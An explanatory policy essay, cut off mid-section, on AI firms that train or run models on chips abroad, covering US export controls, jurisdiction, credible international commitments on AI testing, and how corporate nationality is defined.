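# AI firms that compute abroad and the reach of their home governments

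## What it means for an AI firm to compute abroad

An AI firm computes abroad when the chips that train or run its models are outside its home state, the country whose government claims the firm as its own, usually because the firm has its headquarters there. The firm may own the chips or rent them. Chinese developers, including ByteDance, rent American-designed chips in Malaysia and neighbouring countries. American labs are building in the Gulf, where the best-known case is Stargate UAE, a data-centre project for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. In each case, the machines that the home government might want to inspect, cap or switch off are in another country. Whether the home government can still bind the firm depends on what has moved abroad and who else has power over it.

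### Chips, data centres and rented computing

A developer needs computing power for training and inference. In training, software processes enormous quantities of text, images and other data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A US rule of January 2025, which the government later rescinded, set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 FLOP. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts that at twice the training run of Meta's Llama 405B. Inference is the running of the finished model each time a user asks it something. It can happen in a different country from training, because the trained weights are a file that the developer can copy to a dozen other countries and use to serve customers from there.

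Both jobs run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. Epoch AI usually measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. Thousands of chips sit together in a data centre, a building whose operator supplies the electricity, cooling and network links.

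Most developers of the most advanced AI models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A cloud company's customer pays for time on its chips and uses them over a network. Export lawyers call this remote access because the customer never takes possession of the chips. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* attributes two-thirds of the global cloud market to three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Other companies, known as cloud resellers, buy or lease capacity and sell it on.

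Four companies can be involved in one conversation with a chatbot. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer in Beijing rents chips from a cloud company in Singapore, which owns them and keeps them in a building that a Malaysian company operates. A bank in Brazil pays for the chatbot. Four legal systems have some claim on the arrangement, and no one company knows all of it. The building's operator can read the electricity meter but may not know whose software is running. The chip owner knows who pays the bill, but if a reseller pays it, the owner may never see the developer's name. Only the developer knows for certain what the job is producing, and the bank sees only the chatbot's answers.

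### Home, host and supplier

In ByteDance's case, the home state is China. Malaysia is a host state because the data centre is on its soil, draws on its grid and needs its permits. The United States is a supplier state, a country that controls a technology the data centre needs. A data centre can have more than one supplier state. A single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips behind almost all of AI's computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But US control is unusually strong because buyers have so few alternatives. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates the 2026 output of AI computing power from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

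One country can fill several of these roles at once. When OpenAI trains a model in Texas, the United States is home, host and supplier. It can also host a Chinese firm, because a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in America and use it from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*).

A country's companies can have a larger or smaller role in the AI supply chain than its territory does. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and links Swiss-headquartered companies to nine of them, but production in Switzerland to only one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with its companies linked to one element and its territory to four. The report adds that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself.

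Host countries compete for this business. American and Chinese companies seeking land, electricity and new customers have pledged to invest billions of dollars in South-east Asia (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive locations, largely because big projects move fastest there. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

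### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state needs a recognised ground to claim authority over conduct. The most familiar ground is territory, so Malaysian law applies to a data centre in Malaysia, whoever owns it. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A state may also claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home or threatens the state's security. Lawyers call the security ground the protective principle.

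Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, think studies of computing power focus too much on territory. When a company operates data centres abroad, its nationality gives its home government a legal "hook" into them, and the company could keep records for that government or enforce its rules. The United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever the companies store it.

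The United States also bases jurisdiction on control of a technology. Its export rules apply to an item wherever it goes, so an advanced Nvidia chip in a Kuala Lumpur warehouse remains subject to them even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American. Lawyers dispute how far this jurisdiction extends, but a buyer who wants more chips has good reason not to test its limits.

These grounds let a government make rules for conduct abroad, but international law gives it much less authority to enforce them there. Without the host's consent, its inspectors cannot enter a foreign data centre, seize servers or arrest staff. If Beijing forbade Chinese firms to train a certain kind of model anywhere in the world, the firms' nationality would be sufficient grounds for the rule. If a Chinese firm's staff in Malaysia ignored it, Chinese police could not raid the site, but Beijing could fine the parent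 company, detain executives who live in China or withdraw the firm's permission to sell there. Governments enforce rules abroad mostly by acting against what a firm has at home, so they have less leverage over a firm that has left little there. Richardson and colleagues also distinguish a claim of authority from actual control, which they say depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

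US export controls restrict the supply of goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a licence to be exported from the United States or re-exported from one foreign country to another. The requirement depends partly on the destination and the recipient. Country Group D:5, the list of arms-embargoed countries, includes China and Russia, and BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom nobody may supply controlled US items without a licence. For chips, BIS also uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Patel and colleagues calculate the H100's TPP as 1,978.9 times 8, or about 15,831. The rules of October 2023 barred chips with a TPP above 4,800 from China and other restricted countries.

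Those controls governed where chips went much more than who used them over a network. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described Chinese customers' use of cloud computing outside China as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists. In November Washington moved to close that route by tightening chip restrictions on four host countries, which CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) names as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. By early December Nanos and colleagues had relayed reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four countries, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. If the reports are right, Washington changed what happens in Malaysian data centres without having officials there.

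### Where the chips are

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Working from customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts the American share of new capacity in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also reports that China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so China's chips are, on average, a good deal weaker.

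Other counts differ, partly because they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75% and China 15% of the total performance in its dataset of large AI machines. Richardson and colleagues cite an American share of 54%, from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, but that figure is not limited to AI chips. Outside these two countries, computing capacity is thinly spread. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of GPUs in public clouds that sorts countries into a "Compute North" with enough hardware to develop models, a "Compute South" that can mainly run them, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

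All of these figures are based on where computing capacity is located. A home government also needs to know how much of its own firms' capacity is abroad, but the evidence on that is much poorer.

The evidence on how much American firms compute abroad is indirect. The rescinded rule of January 2025 would have required the American cloud companies with the widest export privileges to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Patel and colleagues, who track the industry data centre by data centre, expected all the major ones to keep well over half there for the next few years. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 data-centre projects, existing and planned, in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with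 a reported AI use. Large American firms can therefore keep most of their capacity at home and still run roughly half of the data-centre capacity in other countries, measured by investment value.

That half is a rough estimate. Richardson and colleagues used money as a stand-in for computing power, and they could not identify the operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the value. Their figure for China is even less reliable. They identified Chinese companies as the operators of only 5% of the projects by value, even though the dataset includes projects inside China. A great deal of Chinese capacity must therefore be missing, and they warn of an underestimate.

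Better estimates of what Chinese firms use abroad cover remote access. Lim (2026), in *How will the chip loophole closure affect China's AI development?*, reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think-tank, expects remote access to make up over a fifth of China's AI computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts it at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argued in May that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's computing power by over 60%. If so, rented chips would be more than a third of the total. But King's figure describes what could be happening, and some of that American cloud capacity is in America rather than a third country.

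The total is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power at the time. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. Any share also goes out of date quickly, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The data support estimates little more precise than "perhaps a fifth or more" for Chinese firms and "less than half" for the large American ones.

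### Two different gaps

People who write about offshore compute often describe a gap or a loophole, which can mean either of two things. One is a gap in denial, where a rival obtains computing power that the United States meant to keep from it. The policy researcher Michelle Nie has this worry in a July 2026 essay, excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, that calls the state of US cloud oversight "a glaring gap" and ties it to competition with China. The other is a gap in control, where a firm escapes its own government's rules by putting its machines or its subsidiary abroad. If American law required a safety test only for models that a firm trains on American soil, a lab could skip the test by training in Abu Dhabi, even with no rival involved.

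The same chips can leave one government with a gap in denial and another with a gap in control. When a Chinese developer rents a cluster in Malaysia, Washington has failed to deny it computing power, and Beijing may have failed to control one of its own firms. If Washington shuts Chinese tenants out of Malaysian data centres, some of their work will go back to chips in China, which Beijing can inspect. An American policy of denial may therefore strengthen China's control of Chinese firms, and it does not increase America's control of an American lab in the Gulf.

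Singapore's government said on 16 November 2026 that it does not condone companies that use their association with the country "to circumvent or violate the laws of other countries" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The American chip rules prompted the statement, but its wording would also apply to a firm evading the laws of its home state.

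## The argument that computing abroad weakens a government's promises

When a government has promised another country something about its firms, gaps in its control over those firms become the other country's problem. Suppose Washington and Beijing each agree to make their AI developers submit large models to outside testing, on condition that the other does the same. The political scientist Slantchev (2014) defines a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the other side acts as the promiser wishes. Neither government will slow its own labs for long unless it believes the other's pledge.

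A credible commitment is a pledge that others have reason to believe because its maker could not easily break it. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction: Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a state gains credibility by tying its hands, so that it cannot go back on its word or would suffer too much if it did. Schelling had threats of war in mind, which a government carries out itself. But companies train AI models, so a government that makes a promise about training must bind those companies as well as itself.

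Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, distinguishes two ways a government can break an agreement. Its defection is voluntary if it breaks the agreement because it benefits from doing so, and involuntary if it means to keep its word but cannot because people at home whose cooperation it needs refuse. Putnam's examples are mostly legislatures, but he also mentions labour unions that could wreck an austerity programme their government had agreed with the International Monetary Fund. An AI lab that moves a training run to another country to avoid a test would also be refusing to cooperate in this sense.

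*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) gives an early version of the worry that high-risk projects will go to countries with less scrutiny if only one country supervises computing providers. The full argument has four premises.

1. A promise about AI firms is credible only if the government that makes it can detect and stop breaches.
2. A government's power to do so is strongest on its own soil.
3. Firms can move training or deployment abroad at a bearable cost.
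4. Host states will not, or cannot, enforce the promise in the home government's place.

If all four hold, other governments have less reason to rely on the promise.

### Premise 1: a promise needs enforcement

Putnam's main case counts against this premise. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan made economic concessions, and the United States promised to lift controls on its oil prices. West Germany and Japan kept their promises more than six months before President Carter acted, and the agreement contained no safeguard against American cheating. Carter still kept his promise, because breaking it would have done serious diplomatic harm. Governments that expect to deal with each other again can sometimes rely on each other's promises without enforcement.

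A training run, though, is not public in the way oil prices are. The Bonn promise also concerned an act of government, while a testing promise depends on what companies do voluntarily. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 53%. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they published, but a foreign government would have little other evidence. High scores in a later round, based on disclosures that outsiders could check, would be good evidence against the premise.

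### Premise 2: power is strongest at home

A government that can inspect data centres at home may not do so. King could only estimate that Chinese firms rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity from cloud companies, with the low end more likely, and knew of no provider that tells the US government how much it rents to them. Some of those chips are in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that the US government cannot know how Chinese customers use rented chips without something like a know-your-customer scheme, which would require cloud companies to identify their clients.

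A home government can also have considerable power over foreign sites. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the US government's power over American companies that run sites abroad may be its most far-reaching policy tool after chip export controls, though they expect that using it would require negotiating with the host countries.

The November 2026 rule that tightened chip exports to South-east Asia and Brazil exempts customers with American headquarters if the exporter files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. If they prove accurate, and the American government requires nothing similar at home, officials could have better records of American companies' chips in South-east Asia than in the United States.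 The argument's premise would then be wrong, at least for detection.

### Premise 3: firms can afford to move

The cost of computing abroad depends on whether a firm moves one training run or the whole company. The thought experiment below sets its threshold at a run of 10^27 FLOP. That is twice the size of the largest run that RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited in September 2025, which trained xAI's Grok 4. Developers often keep such figures secret, so a later model may already have passed the threshold. At 40% of the H100's rated 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about five months. OpenAI's whole capacity, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, would finish it in nine days.

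Differences in electricity prices are small compared with the cost of building a data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of computing load and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. A difference of two cents per kilowatt-hour would change its yearly electricity bill by about $30 million, less than half of 1% of that capital cost. Delay is far more expensive. The Carnegie Endowment put its cost at over $500 million a year for a 100-megawatt American site. A host that already has a building and a grid connection can therefore attract a developer even if its power is not cheap.

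The shortage of good chips at home gives Chinese firms a further reason to compute abroad. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or $80,000 a chip. Horinger cost about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, and a B200 does the work of more than two H100s. The comparison is crude, since Tencent is paying for temporary access and Horinger's cost covered a building full of chips, but it suggests that renting abroad is no great sacrifice. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists limited allocations, slow cross-border links and queues as drawbacks. Chinese customers have also reserved much of South-east Asia's capacity for five to seven years, so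 a firm that wanted to escape a new rule within months might find no room.

The American licence requirement is now the largest obstacle for these firms. Under the November rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. That is about 760 H100s, which would need some 53 years to perform 10^27 FLOP. Any Chinese tenant that uses enough American chips to break the promise is therefore far above the licence threshold. Data centres that already serve such tenants have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, and whether premise 3 holds for Chinese firms will depend largely on how BIS decides those applications.

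Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that an American lab trying to get beyond Washington's reach would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property all at once. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a leading lab would need millions. The president could refuse export licences for the chips and could block the payments under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the government to freeze assets during a declared emergency. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. A lab that abandoned its American assets would still have to find chips, banks and investors that Washington could not threaten.

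Readers on the forum LessWrong found some weak points in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. One doubted that export law covers model weights at all. The November rule partly supports this doubt, since it formally removed the control category that the Biden administration had created for them. Another reader pointed out that a lab could move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting American data centres. A third asked how the essay's argument fits with the Gulf data centres that Washington has allowed. The reply was that chip exports bring American companies profits, while a lab's departure would not. That seems right for a lab trying to leave the US, but it doesn't address a lab that trains one model in Abu Dhabi with the White House's approval.

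Weights also need protection wherever they go. The 16 companies in the White House study averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 scored zero, so most had published little to show that they could protect a model even at home. A foreign site adds another building, another set of staff and another government to worry about. Staffing adds little difficulty for a single run, because most engineers can work on a remote cluster from their usual desks.

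Premise 3 is thus true of a training run but mostly false of a company, because the affordable moves leave the company's headquarters, executives, bank accounts and home customers within its home government's reach. A firm that rents chips in another country gains some secrecy but little protection from punishment if its government finds out.

### Evidence on regulatory flight

Companies often say that strict rules will drive them away. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" would send AI development to countries with little oversight, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this. China, the usual example of a less regulated rival, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release.

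The evidence that companies leave is weak. Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus* reports that AI firms are leaving Norway faster because they fear its plan to adopt the European Union's AI law. In Colorado, which passed an AI law in 2024, PYMNTS cites a chamber of commerce report that counts 98 companies as lost. That total includes both companies that left and companies that considered Colorado but chose somewhere else, and the chamber has an interest in the result. A company that moves from Denver to Texas is also still under federal law. But a threat to leave can weaken a promise even if no company goes. The clearest effect in Colorado was on the law itself, which legislators began rewriting after months of complaints.

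Economists have much better data on polluting industries. According to the pollution-haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules drive factories to countries with lax ones. Early studies found little sign of this, and later ones found moderate effects. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, estimated that tighter American air-quality law led the multinationals it covered to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by 9%, with no preference for poor countries. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, suggested that one reason the average effect looks small is that the dirtiest industries tend to be the hardest to move. They found a larger effect in industries that can relocate easily. Rented computing is very easy to move because the customer owns no plant, but a lab with its own gigawatt campus is, like a steelworks,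 hard to relocate.

AI companies also have few destinations to choose from. Most countries lack the chips, energy and skilled people to train the most advanced models, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out. But Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* predicts that AI will give companies a wider choice of countries as they come to depend less on specialised staff. If so, the older findings may understate how much companies will move in future.

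### Premise 4: hosts will not enforce

Malaysia looks like a counterexample. Two days after BIS released the November rule, the Malaysian trade minister said that data-centre operators should comply with it (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). The government had a great deal to lose, having attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in nine months (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

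But Malaysia was deferring to the country that supplies its chips. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and new licence requirements, and Malaysian data centres cannot easily replace Nvidia's chips. China could not make a comparable threat to enforce a testing rule of its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using the same pressure for safety, by selling the latest chips only to those who take part in a testing regime. Without such pressure, a host would be enforcing another country's promise at its own expense. If a host cut off a paying tenant at the home government's request when its chip supply was not at risk, that would be strong evidence against premise 4.

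### Four cases under one promise

Suppose the United States and China each promise that none of their firms will train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without outside testing. Four firms then do something that might break the promise.

Suppose a Chinese lab breaks a promise China has made by renting 100,000 chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and training for five months. Such an arrangement is realistic, since *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre. The chip operator could see most of the breach, because the number of chips and the length of the rental limit the FLOP the lab could have used. Beijing would learn of it only if the lab told it or an official asked. The operator could cut the lab off, Malaysia or Washington could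 press the operator to do so, and Beijing could order the parent company to stop. Other governments would struggle to tell whether Beijing had failed to prevent the breach or had chosen to ignore it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists this among the open problems for any treaty. Putnam warned that a government may pass off deliberate cheating as inability, and the involvement of a reseller in Johor would make that excuse easier to believe.

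If an American lab trains a model in Abu Dhabi, its home government is also the state that supplies the chips. Washington decides whether the chips may go to the Emirates, can attach conditions to the export licence, and can reach the lab's executives and money. The data centre's operator could see the training run, and the Emirati authorities could stop it. Beijing could at best estimate the size of the site from satellite images, much as Epoch AI did for Horinger, and would learn nothing about what ran inside. An untested model from Abu Dhabi would break America's promise, and Washington could hardly claim that it had been unable to keep it. The breach would look like voluntary defection, or like the result of a law that Congress had written to cover only American soil.

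The third firm began in China but has reincorporated in Singapore, where its founders and headquarters now are, and it has no Chinese parent. Its cloud provider could see the run. Singapore could stop it, and so could Washington, which now requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Singapore. Beijing might still have influence over staff or relatives in China, but no longer over a head office. No one clearly broke a promise. American licensing depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as BIS (2026) set out in May, and by that test the firm is no longer Chinese. Singapore promised nothing. This case does the most damage to a promise about "our firms", because an untested model exists even though both governments that made promises can truthfully claim to have kept them.

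The last lab trains its model at home and runs it only abroad. If it skipped the test, it broke the promise at home, where its government could have inspected the data centre and stopped the run. Moving the finished weights abroad doesn't hide how the lab made them. If the model passed, running it in Brazil breaks no promise about training. This changes if the promise covers models in use. Cloud platforms can already confine a model to chosen regions, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that such arrangements keep the audit logs in the same region, so the home government's evidence would also be abroad. A lab could also stop training at 9 × 10^26 FLOP at home, copy the weights to a foreign cluster and finish there. Neither site would record a run above the threshold, so finding the breach would require adding the two runs together.

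## National firms and their foreign subsidiaries

A promise about "our firms" works only if both governments agree which firms those are. Lawyers use four main tests of a company's nationality, and these tests can give the same company three different nationalities.

### Four tests of nationality

The simplest test of a company's nationality is its place of incorporation, the country under whose law it is registered. The International Court of Justice relied on this test in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, when it rejected Belgium's claim over a company registered in Canada, although Belgium said that its nationals held most of the shares. Anyone can check where a company is registered, but founders can register one in the Cayman Islands without hiring anyone or running any computers there.

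Under the headquarters test, a company belongs to the country where it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its head office. A head office is harder to fake than a registration because senior managers have to live near it, though a small firm can move its managers fairly quickly.

Regulators who rely on share ownership often set the threshold at 50%. This test is inconclusive when funds from a dozen countries hold the shares, and it can mislead when the founders' shares carry extra votes.

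Actual control belongs to whoever can appoint the directors, approve the budget and dismiss the chief executive. The US Export Administration Act of 1979 used a version of this test when it defined a "United States person" to include a foreign subsidiary that an American company controlled "in fact" (Perlow, 1983, *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*). Of the four tests, control is the closest to what a government wants to know, but it is the hardest to prove, since the evidence may be in a private contract or a phone call.

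A hypothetical AI developer is registered in the Cayman Islands and has its head office in Beijing. American funds hold 60% of its shares, but its founders, who live in Beijing, hold most of the votes. The developer wholly owns a Malaysian company that runs its data centre in Johor. A separate hypothetical start-up is registered in Singapore and has its head office there. Its founders, Chinese citizens who now live in Singapore, own 70% of it.

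| Test | Cayman developer run from Beijing | Its Malaysian subsidiary | Singapore start-up with Chinese founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Cayman Islands | Malaysia | Singapore |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent | China | China | Singapore |
| Share ownership | United States | United States, through the parent | China |
| Actual control | China | China | Singapore, unless Beijing has a hold on the founders |

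ByteDance resembles the developer in the table. Its parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and has its main offices in Beijing, but TikTok's chief executive told the US Congress in 2023 that global investors held about 60% of the parent.

A government trying to deny chips to a rival has reason to combine the tests, because each additional test covers more firms. But a government trying to regulate its own firms gains little by claiming a company it cannot punish. Place of incorporation would be a poor test for that purpose, since a lab could escape it by filing papers in another country. Headquarters is a better guide to where a firm's executives and bank accounts are, but it fails for firms like the Singapore start-up, as Beijing found when the AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore.

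### The headquarters test for chips

The first US controls on AI chips, in 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could still buy them for a data centre in another country. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. This applied wherever the data centre was, even in allied countries. BIS explained that Chinese companies could otherwise set up cloud servers abroad and keep training AI models there.

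An exporter needed this licence only if it had "knowledge", at the time of export, that the chips were going to such a company. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. A seller may still struggle to identify a buyer's ultimate parent, especially if the buyer is a company like Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that began as part of a Chinese gaming group. The test also didn't cover Chinese firms that only rented chips, a gap that BIS addressed in November 2026.

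For a year, exporters had reason to doubt that the headquarters test still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the test, for the most advanced chips, into a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply the chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries anywhere outside the United States. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) clarified that the requirement covered servers and other equipment containing the chips.

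A BIS spokesperson told Tolomia (2026) that these requirements had been in place since 2023. Some exporters may have ignored them. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* calls the number of chips that went to such subsidiaries during the year unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy AI chips* relays a claim that it was hundreds of thousands, and suggests these purchases could help explain a 366% increase in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. Smuggling or purchases by ordinary cloud companies could also explain the increase. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they already had.

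A licence requirement also does not always lead to a refusal. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the bureau used to presume that it would deny licences for high-performance AI chips bound for China. Since 15 January 2026 it has judged applications for some of them case by case, under strict conditions.

Washington designed the headquarters test to deny chips to rivals, but a government could use the same wording to bind its own firms. Congress could require outside testing of any large model trained anywhere in the world by a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. An American lab could not then avoid the testing by putting a subsidiary in charge of a training run in Abu Dhabi. Such a law would need to define "headquartered", which BIS did not do in the May guidance, preferably in a way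 that would prevent a lab from escaping the law by moving its chief executive's office abroad.

### The 50% rule for affiliates

BIS has tried using share ownership to decide which companies the Entity List covers. Under its older standard, a listing covered the named company and any branch that was not legally distinct from it. Separately incorporated subsidiaries had to be listed themselves, so a listed company could create a new one abroad and keep buying through it until BIS listed that one too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%. The US Treasury already used this threshold for its financial sanctions.

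In the rule's worked example, listed company A owns 35% of company C, and listed company B owns 15%. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the restrictions apply to C, on the stricter of A's and B's terms. BIS then treats C as if it were a listed company. Because C owns half of company D, the restrictions apply to D as well, even though multiplying the stakes along the chain would give A and B only a quarter of D.

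A listed company's 49% stake falls below the threshold, but BIS treats a significant minority stake, or shared board members, as a red flag that calls for further checks. An exporter that knows a listed company has a stake but not how large it is must determine the size, find an exception or apply for a licence. Exporters are liable even for honest mistakes.

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November as part of a trade deal with China, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) provided for the rule's automatic return in November 2026. Days before that date, the bureau extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*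 (2026). In return, Beijing extended its own suspensions by two months, including its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, as Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

The older standard applies again in the meantime, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. If Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer that BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025, set up a separate company in Malaysia, that company would need a licence for advanced AI chips because of the headquarters test. But it could buy many less advanced American goods without the licence that Zhipu itself needs. A treaty that borrowed its definition of a national firm from US export law would have an unstable definition, because Washington and Beijing have been trading changes to it for changes to tariffs and port fees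 every few months.

### Two governments, one subsidiary

Both US rules restrict what others may sell to a subsidiary. It is harder for a home government to tell a subsidiary what to do, because the subsidiary is a separate legal person under the host state's law. The home government can claim authority over the subsidiary directly or order the parent to use its votes and its power to appoint directors.

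Sweden applied its 1985 restrictions on investment in South Africa through parent companies, which had to use their control over foreign subsidiaries to prevent such investments (Small 1988, *Managing Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Problems*). But Sweden accepted that it should not force its companies to break the law of the country they were operating in. Small, who handled jurisdiction disputes at the US State Department, also reports that in 1957 Washington ordered Ford in the United States to stop its Canadian subsidiary from selling 1,000 trucks to China, and the sale did not go ahead.

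A similar order failed in France. Fruehauf-France, whose majority owners were American, had agreed to supply trailers and other equipment to the French truck maker Berliet, which planned to export them to China. In 1964 the US government, under its China embargo, ordered the American parent to stop the sale. The parent told Fruehauf-France to cancel, but Berliet refused to release it from the contract. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports, and the company faced damages of more than five million francs. If Fruehauf-France had collapsed, more than 600 French employees would have lost their jobs.

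The French minority directors took the dispute to a commercial court, which ordered the company to complete the contract and put a temporary administrator in charge. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May 1965. The Americans kept their shares, but the appointment took away their control of the company, on which the US government's order had depended.

After Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned exports of American equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, even for goods with no American content, and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The extension applied to contracts already signed. The US Commerce Department estimated that it affected about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries.

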